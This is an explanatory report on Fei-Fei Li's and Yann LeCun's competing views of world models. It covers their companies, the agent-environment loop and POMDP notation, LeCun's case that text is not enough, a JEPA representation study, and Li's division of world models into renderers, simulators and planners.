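# Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun on world models as AI's next step beyond text

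## What Li and LeCun said in June 2026, and what a world model is

A world model is a learned model of how an environment looks, behaves or responds to action. A robot with a good world model could predict, before moving its arm, that a cup pushed past the edge of a table would fall. The idea has a long history in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, and it has lately become a business too. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, in San Francisco, and Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), in Paris, have raised more than $2 billion between them to build world models. Li and LeCun use the term differently. Li focuses on simulating explicit three-dimensional worlds, while LeCun wants a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions in an abstract form, without drawing the scene.

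### The coverage in June 2026

In late June, Associated Press technology writer Matt O'Brien covered both Li and LeCun in a story from Providence, Rhode Island. It ran on 23 June as ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) and on 24 June, in Fortune, as the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). O'Brien began with Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Castricato had come to think that the fundamental research on LLMs was over and only applications remained, so he left his doctorate at Brown University and started a company, Overworld, to build world models. He has a competing product to sell, but his view gives a fair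 idea of the mood O'Brien described.

O'Brien quoted Li's remark that "world model" is "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", and reported her distinction between language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, and world models, which learn the statistical structure of space and time. LeCun called the term a fast-growing buzzword and defined a world model as what enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". O'Brien noted that definitions vary with what people hope to build, and summarised Li's three kinds of world model: renderers, which output pixels; simulators, which output the state of a world; and planners, which output actions.

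The story mostly covers two uses of world models, robots and games. Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on robotics for more than four decades, pointed out that a chatbot cannot pick up a coffee mug. That requires a machine to deal with the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact between hand and cup, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word. He hopes world models will be a faster and cheaper way to develop robots that can do it. For games, Overworld is building scenes, such as a spooky forest, that adapt as a character walks through them and handles the objects in them.

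O'Brien also spoke to Steve Jang, an investor at Kindred Ventures. The firm has backed Overworld, as well as Causal Labs, which models the weather, and Extropic, which designs chips suited to world models. Jang expects many types of model to coexist. O'Brien conceded that the near-term applications are harder to see than those of AI coding tools.

The quotations from Li and LeCun come from different occasions, nearly three weeks apart. LeCun's come from a podcast interview with Jacob Effron dated 15 May, Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), which was mostly about his view that LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Li's come from an essay dated 3 June, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The company's list of posts, World Labs' *Research & Insights*, credits the essay to the "World Labs team", but it is written in the first person as Li, and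 the Associated Press treated it as hers.

A recording of LeCun's talk at an ETH Zurich event on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a body, went online on 1 June as *World Models* (2026). He had used nearly the same title for a lecture at Brown on 1 April, and the slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, open with the question of why AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table. On 2 June, the day before her essay came out, Li discussed spatial intelligence with Emily Chang at Bloomberg Tech in San Francisco, in *World Labs' Fei-Fei Li on Creating Large World Models*. Spatial intelligence is her term for the ability to perceive, imagine, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. LeCun was in the news again on 18 June for calling Elon Musk's company xAI a failure and warning that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices, according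 to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Li is best known for creating ImageNet, a huge database of pictures, about two decades ago. It helped make deep learning possible, which is why journalists call her the "godmother of AI" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). She earned a physics degree from Princeton in 1999. According to the speaker's biography in Webex's *3D & AI*, she directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018, became a founding co-director of the university's Human-Centered AI Institute, and spent a sabbatical in 2017–2018 as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud. She was already arguing publicly for spatial intelligence in May 2024.

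She co-founded World Labs that year and, as CGTN (2026) reported, raised $230 million in September 2024 to launch it. A $1 billion round followed on 18 February 2026. According to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026), the investors included the chip companies AMD and Nvidia, and the design-software firm Autodesk, which invested $200 million and took on an advisory role. World Labs did not disclose its valuation at the time. In July it bought the company SceniX as part of a move into robotics.

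World Labs, an independent startup at the time of the June coverage, now belongs to AMD. On 28 September AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, the best public figure for the company's value. Oreskovic reported that the two companies had worked together since 2025 on running World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips, and that Li described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as a friend and an early investor. AMD announced on 16 November that the purchase was complete, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to Su. Under the plan described in Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), her team will keep working on models and also advise AMD's engineers on future hardware.

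### Yann LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design used in much of modern computer vision. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He has been a professor at New York University throughout the period this report covers. He was also the founding director of Meta's research laboratory FAIR (2013–2017) and then Meta's chief AI scientist (2018–2025), according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026).

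He left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. LeCun was already discussing the company on a podcast of 15 December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), but Oreskovic dates its launch to March 2026. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), about as much as World Labs raised in February. It is based in Paris and also has offices in New York. Its technical work is based on JEPA, LeCun's method of predicting abstract representations.

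### An agent, a cup and a loop

In her essay, Li tries to clear up the confusion over the term with a diagram that has appeared in reinforcement learning textbooks for decades. It shows an agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, in a loop with its surroundings.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup from the table to the sink. The *state* is everything that is true at that moment, including where the cup stands, what it weighs, whether there is tea in it, how slippery the glaze is, and where the robot's fingers are. The robot never sees the full state. It gets an *observation*, here a camera image of the near side of the cup, taken from too low an angle to show any tea. It then takes an *action*, closing its fingers and lifting. The action changes the state, since the cup rises and the tea sloshes, and the new state produces a new image. The robot uses that image to choose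 its next action, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

The formal name for this arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Write *s* for the present state, *s′* for the next one, *a* for the action, *o* for the observation and *g* for the goal. The vertical bar means "given". Three probability distributions then describe the loop:

| Part | What it gives | In the kitchen |
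|---|---|---|
| Transition, *p(s′ \| s, a)* | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | How likely the cup is to rise, slip or spill if the robot lifts it this way |
| Observation, *p(o \| s)* | How likely each observation is, given the state | What the camera shows when the cup is in this position |
| Policy, *π(a \| o, g)* | How likely the agent is to choose each action, given what it observes and what it wants | Whether the robot grips, nudges or waits |

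The first two belong to the world and the third to the agent. "Markov" refers to the assumption in the transition that earlier history adds nothing to the prediction once the present state is known. "Partially observable" refers to the gap between *s* and *o*. Textbook versions also include a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize. Li leaves it out of her account of the loop, and in the notation above the goal *g* takes its place.

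Because one image can fit many states, a capable agent keeps a running estimate of what it cannot see. Call this belief *b(s)*, the probability the agent gives to each state. After an action *a* and a new observation *o′*, the laws of probability fix the new belief:

*b′(s′) ∝ p(o′ | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)*

The agent predicts how its action would change each state it considered possible, then gives more weight to the outcomes that match what it now observes. In an example with invented numbers, the robot cannot tell whether the cup is full, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. In its experience, a nudged cup slides a long way nine times in ten if it is empty and twice in ten if it is full. The robot nudges the cup, and its camera, which is reliable, shows a long slide. The probability that the cup is empty is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, so the robot can lift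 it with less risk of a spill. The robot could learn about the inside of the cup without looking there only because it had a model of how cups respond to nudges.

LeCun's definition matches the first row of the table almost word for word. In the April lecture, as Brown University (2026) reported it, he described a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action one imagines taking. Because the prediction comes before the movement, an agent can compare several possible actions and carry out only the best. Li uses the term more broadly. She regards the various things now called world models as projections of the same loop, each of which outputs a different piece of it. A network that maps camera images straight to arm movements has learned a policy, and Li would count it as one kind of world model, a planner. Under LeCun's definition, it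 is a world model only if it also predicts what the movement will do.

*From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, the French data protection authority, makes a similar distinction. It describes early work as aiming to capture the mechanisms of the physical world. In the approach it associates with LeCun, the model must also predict possible future states.

Two people who agree to learn the transition must still decide what form *s* should take inside a computer. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, while the position and orientation of a rigid cup take six. A designer can have the machine predict every pixel of the next image, the geometry of the next scene, or a *representation*, which is a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from the image and that keeps only some of its information. Predicting pixels spends effort on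 details such as the grain of the table. Predicting geometry needs three-dimensional data, which Li says is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. With a learned representation, it is uncertain whether the network has kept the right information.

### Where the term comes from

Li traces the phrase "world model" to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. A creature with such a model can try out an action in its head and discover a mistake without getting hurt.

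Engineers arrived at much the same idea through optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system towards a target. By the 1960s they were using equations of motion to predict how a spacecraft would respond to its thrusters, then choosing the thrusts that gave the best predicted path. In 1965 the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström worked out the harder case in which the controller has only partial information about the system's state, now called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In all of this work people supplied the model. They could write down the physics of a rocket, but not of everything that happens in a kitchen.

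Neural networks offered a way to learn the model from examples, and Li says neural network researchers adopted the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1990, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow, at Stanford, trained one network to predict how a simulated trailer truck would move for a given turn of the steering wheel. They then used it to train a second network to back the truck up to a loading dock. The first network was a world model in LeCun's sense, and the second was a policy. But the truck's state was a handful of numbers that the researchers had chosen beforehand, while a robot in a kitchen starts from camera images. LeCun told anneliesgamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he has worked for more than 15 years on systems that learn how the world evolves and what a sequence of actions will lead to. Li describes the field as making the same bet it has made since the late 1980s,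 that a rich enough model of the world is all an agent needs to see worlds, build them and act in them. Both think machines should learn from more than text, but they have built their companies around different answers to which part of this loop a machine should learn, and in what form.

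## The argument that text is not enough

Li and LeCun agree that a machine cannot learn everything it needs to know about the physical world by reading. Li claims little more than that, but LeCun also believes that LLMs will stop improving well short of human intelligence, however much text they are trained on. The events of 2026 have made that belief much harder to defend.

In her June essay for World Labs, Li credits language models with an "extraordinary command of concepts, vocabulary, and reasoning". She thinks they miss how physical things look and behave, including how light falls on a wall, how a garden looks from a spot where nobody has photographed it, and how an object moves when pushed. A thousand-word description of a garden could still leave out most of what a painter would need to draw it from the gate. Her argument implies that a robot gardener would have to learn about gardens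 from more than text, but it sets no limit on what language models can do with words.

LeCun makes the argument more harshly. At Brown in April, he said that almost none of today's AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, can predict the outcome of what they do. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". In June he went further, telling anneliesgamble, in an interview published by an investor in his company, that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He accepts that they are useful and that people will pay for them. But he argues that an agent must be able to predict consequences in order to plan, and that a machine that cannot plan will not match a human.

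LeCun's case is partly about data and partly about how LLMs work. An LLM produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends a fixed amount of computation on each. It does not compare several possible answers and pick the best. Developers get LLMs to reason by having them write out intermediate steps. LeCun considers this a very inefficient workaround because people do most of their reasoning without words.

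### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun has made the same calculation in talk after talk. He estimates that a typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens, and that each token takes up about 3 bytes:

*30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or about 10¹⁴*

A person would need some 400,000 years to read all that, he says, which works out at about nine hours a day at 250 words a minute. He then considers a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

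*16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes*

The totals are about the same. LeCun told his audience in Zurich that 16,000 hours is a small amount of video, roughly what people upload to YouTube in half an hour. He concluded that nobody will get to human-like intelligence by training on text alone. He repeated the comparison at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, which Dina (2026) reported under the headline *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but the inputs are too rough to put either total ahead.

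The arithmetic is correct, but bytes measure storage, and the same number of bytes can hold very different amounts of information. In text, the three bytes of the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's figures, but learns almost nothing from them after the first few seconds.

LeCun anticipates the objection that video is much more redundant than text, and replies that redundancy is an advantage. He favors self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict a hidden part of its data from the rest. This works only if the visible part carries some information about the hidden part, which is why nobody can learn to predict the next digit in a random string. In video, nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the camera moves, so a network that has to predict the shift can learn about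 depth. He adds that too much redundancy is no good either, so footage of a bedroom wall would be of little use.

That is a good defence of video as training material, but it weakens the argument from byte counts. If learnable structure is what matters, equal totals of 10¹⁴ bytes are uninformative, because nobody knows how much structure the text or the visual data contains. The comparison also cannot show that text lacks what a child learns by looking. People blind from birth receive no visual data and still grow up with human intelligence. LeCun said in Zurich that touch probably supplies a similar volume of data. That may be the right answer, but it shifts the argument from vision to contact with the world in general, and he gave no separate calculation for touch.

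The calculation also describes a model that reads only text, but developers now train their leading models on images and video too. LeCun discussed this approach with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. Engineers cut each image into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers much like the one that stands for a word, and train a huge model to predict what comes next. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well", LeCun said, because nobody can predict a video in all its detail. He may be right, but his objection is then to the method of prediction and no longer to a shortage of visual data.

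### Theorems, code and computer networks

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky included in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI had already released a solution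 to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sarcastically titled his blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), using a dismissive name for LLMs from 2021.

In the June interview, LeCun had already made an exception for coding and mathematics, where, he said, "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". In Zurich he grouped theorem proving with chess and symbolic integration as tasks that people find hard but that turn out not to be hard for computers. He told Manyika that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can grade its own attempts. He also said that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best "are no longer pure LLMs".

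If the claim covers only pure LLMs, it is fairly safe, but few people outside a laboratory use them. The companies LeCun criticises sell systems that are trained on problems with checkable answers, use software tools and test their own work. If those systems are not LLMs, then the hundreds of billions of dollars he complained about at Brown are not an investment in LLMs either.

His exception for coding may also be broader than he intended. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires dividing up the job, deciding what to do first and anticipating what each change might break. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its toughest simulated company network in every completed run, without human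 help. Breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, each of which has to leave the next one possible, and most people would call that planning.

LeCun could answer that the agents were reacting to feedback rather than predicting anything. Nobody was defending the simulated network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. A failed command there does little harm, so an agent can keep trying until something works, whereas a robot that drops a glass cannot try again with the same glass. Success rates do not show what a model computed before it acted, so his claim about the mechanism may still be correct. But in June he also drew the practical conclusion that LLMs are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and "certainly planning". The part about planning now looks wrong for work that a person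 can do through a computer.

How much credit Claude deserves for the Riemann proof is debatable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work over several months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. Marcus (2026) writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the result fills about 250,000 pages and has so far taught mathematicians no general lessons. Marcus's account fits what LeCun told Manyika, that AI will long remain a tool that scientists direct much as a supervisor directs a doctoral student.

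It fits less well with LeCun's test of intelligence, the ability "to solve new problems you've not been trained to solve". No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. LeCun would probably point to how much mathematics Claude had learned from. In Zurich he said that engineers can solve any particular task if they put in enough effort, and that intelligence lies in learning new tasks quickly from few examples. This is a reasonable point, but it makes his prediction about human-level intelligence hard to test, because if no single achievement can count as evidence of intelligence, a long list of them may not persuade him either.

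### Planning and handling a cup

LeCun's most convincing evidence, which he gave at RAISE, is that there are still no domestic robots and no "level five" cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions. He said that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video or industrial sensors, and that machines cannot yet do what a ten-year-old can do, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

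The missing robots are weak evidence that LLMs cannot plan. A chatbot can explain how to clear a dinner table in a sensible order, such as scraping off the leftovers before putting the plates in the dishwasher. But it cannot tell from text how hard to squeeze a wet glass, or notice within a few hundredths of a second that the glass has begun to slip. A robot needs those abilities too, along with good hands and a price that a household can afford. If it lacks any one of these, it could fail even with a good plan.

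The gap does support Li's claim, and the part of LeCun's about what he calls continuous, high-dimensional and noisy data. Reading about cups is poor preparation for picking one up. Experiments with robots are needed to test whether a world model, in LeCun's sense or Li's, is better preparation.

### The October study

On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a colleague at AMI Labs and Brown, posted a paper that admirers took as proof of LeCun's position. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, quoted an AI influencer who said on X that LeCun had been right. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested how closely the way text models organise captions matches the way a vision model organises pictures. A small text model matched the vision model more closely than LLMs up to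 660 times its size did.

The contest comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. The test uses 1,024 images with captions. A vision network turns each image into a representation, and a text network does the same for each caption. For every pair *i*, researchers find the ten images most similar to image *i* according to the vision network, and the ten captions most similar to caption *i* according to the text network. They then count how many of the same pairs turn up in both lists, *Vᵢ* and *Tᵢ*, and average the result:

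*score = (1/1,024) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / 10*

Suppose the vision network places a photograph of a harbour close to photographs of boats and beaches. If the text network places the harbour's caption close to the captions of those photographs, the score goes up. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

For vision, Balestriero and LeCun used DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text. Their own text model is a JEPA with 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It was trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, but not on the images themselves. Each image had three texts, a short description from the web page and two captions generated by an AI program. Training pushed the model to give different texts about the same image similar representations, while a second part of the training objective prevented it from giving every text the same one. If one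 text mentions a dog on a beach and another a puppy by the sea, the model does best by representing the animal and the shore and ignoring the wording.

| Text model | Parameters | Score against DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM from Alibaba | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B, an LLM from Meta | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
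| JEPA, two altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |

The best model therefore matched fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Qwen about one and a half. The best model also kept its lead with other vision networks and on a second set of 5,000 captioned images. The small model was also trained on less than a hundredth as much text as the big LLMs.

The last two rows are controls of the same size trained on the same texts, and they are more informative than the comparison with Qwen. One learned to predict the next token, as an LLM does, and needed 900 million training samples to reach 0.111. The winning kind of JEPA reached 0.109 with 21.6 million, about 42 times fewer. The other control was also a JEPA, but it saw two altered copies of a single text and did worst of all. The gain therefore came from pairing different descriptions of one scene, not from using a JEPA alone. In a smaller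 experiment, Balestriero and LeCun also gave a next-token model two captions of the same image together, and its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043. That suggests the training objective matters as well as the extra information.

The captions are the main weakness, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Two of every three came from a program that had learned from images, so the text model received some visual knowledge indirectly. When they replaced the captions with reworded versions of the web description in a smaller run, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The model's lead over Qwen and Llama therefore depends on captions from a program trained on images. The comparison with the controls avoids this problem because they used the same texts, but the researchers tuned their settings only for the winning design. One of that design's four training runs, with a different setting, reached only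 0.121. The average of all four, 0.168, still beats every LLM in the comparison.

There are also doubts about the hypothesis behind the test. In April, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) had called the experimental evidence for it fragile. Researchers at EPFL, in Lausanne, found a more nuanced picture than the original paper had suggested, according to the university's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*.

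LeCun can fairly cite the study as evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn how scenes relate to one another. But it doesn't support the view that text is not enough, since the winner was trained only on text. A November paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), is a bigger problem for that view. Researchers took the vector for a word from a text-only LLM, rotated it and added the result to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model then reported a different object in that region and nowhere else. The LLM had learned something about objects from text alone that a model with vision could use, although recognising a cup is still far from knowing how it will slide.

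Neither paper tests a world model in LeCun's sense, because neither involves predicting the result of an action. Balestriero and LeCun say that their mathematical analysis does not cover JEPAs of that kind. The analysis treats a camera's viewpoint as a detail to discard because a caption does not specify it, but they note that a world model acting through a camera would have to keep track of it. Their small model also cannot answer a question or write a program, so it is no substitute for the LLMs it beat. LeCun does not always treat JEPAs and LLMs as rivals. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adapts JEPA-style training to LLMs.

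### LeCun's forecasts

In the podcast interview of 15 May, LeCun predicted that the AI industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. He also expects models like JEPA to dominate within five years. Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a machine-made summary of the interview, adds a target of 12 to 18 months, or between May and November 2027, for demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare.

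As of early December 2026, the first of these deadlines is only months away. Investors have backed world models through AMI Labs and World Labs, and research on JEPA is growing. LeCun counted about 1,700 papers that mention the method by name. In October, *RoboJEPA* (2026) described robot world models in eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. In November, *La-JEPA* (2026) reported a compact robot controller that succeeded in 95.2% of attempts at 20 simulated tasks under standard conditions, and in 56.5% when the researchers varied the scene at random. The controller beat an earlier JEPA-based system by 15.3 and 19.6 percentage points, respectively.

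Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still build their leading products on LLMs, and the autumn's mathematical results have given them little reason to stop. LeCun's forecast for early 2027 has largely come true already if "recognise" means that companies see a need for world models alongside LLMs. If it means that they accept LLMs as a dead end, they would have to make a remarkable change of view within a few months. His five-year forecast runs to about 2031. At Brown he was more cautious about that period, saying that at the very best researchers might by then be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. His reason was that in 70 years AI has always proved harder than people thought.

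## Li's three kinds of world model: renderers, simulators and planners

Li has defined world models in two essays, about seven months apart, and the definitions do not quite match. In *From Words to Worlds*, published on 10 November 2025, she said a world model needs three capabilities. It must be *generative*, producing worlds that stay consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must be *multimodal*, accepting images, video, depth maps, text, gestures or actions and using them to work out the state of the world as completely as it can. It must also be *interactive*, outputting the next state when given an action. She thought it conceivable that a model given a goal would also predict what to do next.

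Most video generators of the time would have failed the standard in Li's November list, which describes what she wants to build, because AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds, as she noted in the same essay. In her June essay for World Labs, she instead sorts systems by what they output, so a video generator counts as a kind of world model even if the flames it draws are physically impossible. These broader categories cover most of what companies already ship.

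The June categories are renderers, simulators and planners. In July, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief that Li co-wrote, proposed a different test for each. The last row of the table gives each function in the notation of the agent's loop.

| | Renderer | Simulator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt, images or a user's actions | A description or recording of a scene, then actions on it | An observation and a goal |
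| Output | Observations, as images or video | The state, including shapes, materials and motion | Actions |
| Users | People looking at a screen | Designers and engineers, and programs such as robot controllers | Robots and vehicles |
| Test | Does it look convincing? | Are the geometry and physics correct? | Does it work repeatedly in varied, real conditions? |
| In symbols | *p(o \| s)* | *p(s′ \| s, a)* | *π(a \| o, g)* |

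Li uses the example of a cup to connect the three kinds of model. She writes that a model that truly understood how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate what happens when something pushes it, and plan how a hand could pick it up.

### Drawing the cup

A renderer, Li says, produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". If it has one photograph of a cup and has to show the cup from behind, it may invent a handle that no camera saw. This is fine for a film but becomes a problem when the viewer keeps moving. Li's example is a drone shot of a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. She classes Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, as a renderer.

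The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), also matches the renderer to the observation part of the loop, *p(o | s)*. But nobody gives a video generator the state. It has only the history *h* of earlier frames and actions, so what it has to learn is

*p(o′ | h, a) = Σₛ′ p(o′ | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)*

where *b(s)* is the belief about the present state that an ideal observer would form from that history. The right-hand side includes the transition, so a generator that always gave the next frame its correct probability would have to behave as if it knew how cups move. It could still learn the left-hand side straight from video, without ever working out anything on the right.

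The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz made roughly this case on Substack two days after Li's essay came out. "Generative models don't contain anything like a simulator or an inner scene", he wrote. He thinks they learn how sequences continue, and that objects in their videos fall and collide because physics had already shaped the footage they learned from. He argues that if the next item in a sequence can be an action, a system that only continues sequences starts to look like an agent, and he asks whether AI needs world models at all.

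Researchers can partly test this by looking inside the generators. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Zixuan Huang, Xiang Li and colleagues (2025) froze video generators trained only on flat video, then trained a small extra network to recover three-dimensional points, depth and camera positions from their internal activity. On a set of large, cluttered scenes, the best generator, WAN2.1-14B, had an average point error of 1.05, compared with 1.38 for Fast3R, a network built for three-dimensional reconstruction, and 2.81 for DINOv2, which processed each frame separately. Fast3R was slightly ahead on a set of single objects, but it had trained on that set. All the errors are relative to another network's estimates of the geometry, not to physical measurements.

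The same seems to hold for physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards, from a finished clip to the random noise a generator starts from, and recorded their internal activity. Some clips showed physically possible events and others impossible ones. A simple classifier using that activity could tell them apart 81% of the time for the best generator, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2, a video model of the type LeCun favours. The classifier did no better than chance (50%) on the compressed video that the generators take as input, so the distinction came from the generators' own processing.

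These results count against Barenholtz's claim that there is nothing like an inner scene. They also make Li's line between renderers and simulators less sharp, although she said only that a renderer has no *explicit* understanding of three-dimensional structure, which remains true. An engineer who wants the width of a doorway needs the number itself, and evidence that it is somewhere in the network is not enough. A classifier can also find information that the generator uses badly, and Esmati and colleagues found the signal in models whose videos still break physical laws.

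### Pushing the cup

A simulator has to get the push right. A cup that starts sliding at speed *v* across a level table travels a distance

*d = v² / (2μg)*

where *μ* measures the friction and *g*, in this formula only, is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second, a cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3 stops after about 4 centimetres, and one with a coefficient of 0.1 after about 13. Either would look natural in a film. If the edge of the table is 8 centimetres away, though, one of the two cups ends up on the floor, and a robot needs to know which.

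Conventional physics engines can do this calculation once somebody has entered the shapes and the friction. *VisualPatchWorld* (Xiong, 2026) adopts Li's scheme and considers such engines the closest thing to her ideal, but points out that a person still has to write down how each new environment changes. A learned simulator would remove that work, but Li lists several reasons why it is hard to build. Three-dimensional data is scarce, particularly data labelled with materials and physical properties. AI-generated geometry can look correct and still have the wrong scale or contain surfaces that pass through each other. A cup generated at twice its true size and the same density would weigh eight times as much, so the simulator would miscalculate the effect of every push. Simulations that combine rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth take orders of magnitude more computation than those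 that handle one of them, and a cup of tea on a tablecloth involves three. Even a good simulator leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how things behave in simulation and in reality.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, assessed learned world models against eight capabilities of conventional simulators and engines. It found that the models showed some preliminary physical understanding, but not strict simulation. In an August interview for Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Li said current benchmarks mostly measure visual quality, and that good results in simulation cannot replace real-world tests.

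Ghosh (2026) objects in *Reduced-Order Models* that none of Li's categories has a place for "the model knowing when it is wrong". Engineers who build simplified models of, say, the airflow in a data centre have long calculated in advance how large a prediction's error can be. Ghosh wants a model for critical systems to predict the result of each proposed action within a certified tolerance, or else signal that it cannot. Li does ask for physical accuracy, but a simulator can be accurate in most cases and still give no warning when it is wrong.

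It is also unclear how much motion a system must handle to count as a simulator. Li's definition requires only that it output the state, so a system that generates a motionless three-dimensional scene would qualify, but the formula *p(s′ | s, a)* requires it to predict the next state after an action. In June Li presented World Labs' product Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes from text or images, as the company's first move into simulation. The July brief lists it among the renderers. The Shanghai team places it between renderers and simulators, because a separate physics engine can use the shapes Marble generates, but shapes alone are not a learned model of how things move.

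### Picking up the cup

A planner receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Li counts several designs as planners, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map images and an instruction directly to movements, and world-action models, which also predict the future as part of choosing what to do. She says that almost all the impressive robot videos of the past two years come from tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks, and that none of the robots has shown it can handle the complexity and duration of real work. The July brief is slightly more positive, saying that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably in limited settings.

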